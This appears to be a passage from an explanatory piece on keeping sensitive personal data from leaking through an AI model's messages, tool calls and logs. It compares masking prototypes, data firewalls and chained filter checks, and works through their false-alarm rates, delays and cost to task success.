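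El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked every sensitive fact in messages and memory unless it was on a list of permitted ones. In 120 tasks, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 tasks, blocking all sharing of sensitive data between agents reduced success to between 35% and 65%. The prototype did much better because it had a list of the facts each channel could carry, which somebody has to write for every kind of task.

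Tool calls are easier to restrict when the tool accepts only fixed fields. The booking system could accept only a time and an engineer's number, with no space for a note. A web search accepts any text, and the search for a driving time needs a starting point. A filter might replace "St Anne's Hospital" with its postal district, which gives nearly the same driving time.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 checks has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one wrong block. If each check wrongly blocks 0.1%, the chance is about 2%. Checks also add delay. Twenty checks run one after another would add 20 seconds if each used a language model that takes one second, but almost nothing if they used pattern matching.

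The company can avoid most of these checks by giving the assistant less information at the start, as the data firewall of Abdelnabi and colleagues does. If the calendar returned only "unavailable until 11", the hospital could not appear in any later text. The assistant would have to estimate the driving time from Maria Lopez's previous job or leave a margin, so the customer might wait an extra half hour. This approach does not work for an assistant that records medical leave for the personnel department, because it needs the reason for the absence. Its traces, notes and logs will contain that reason unless something removes it.
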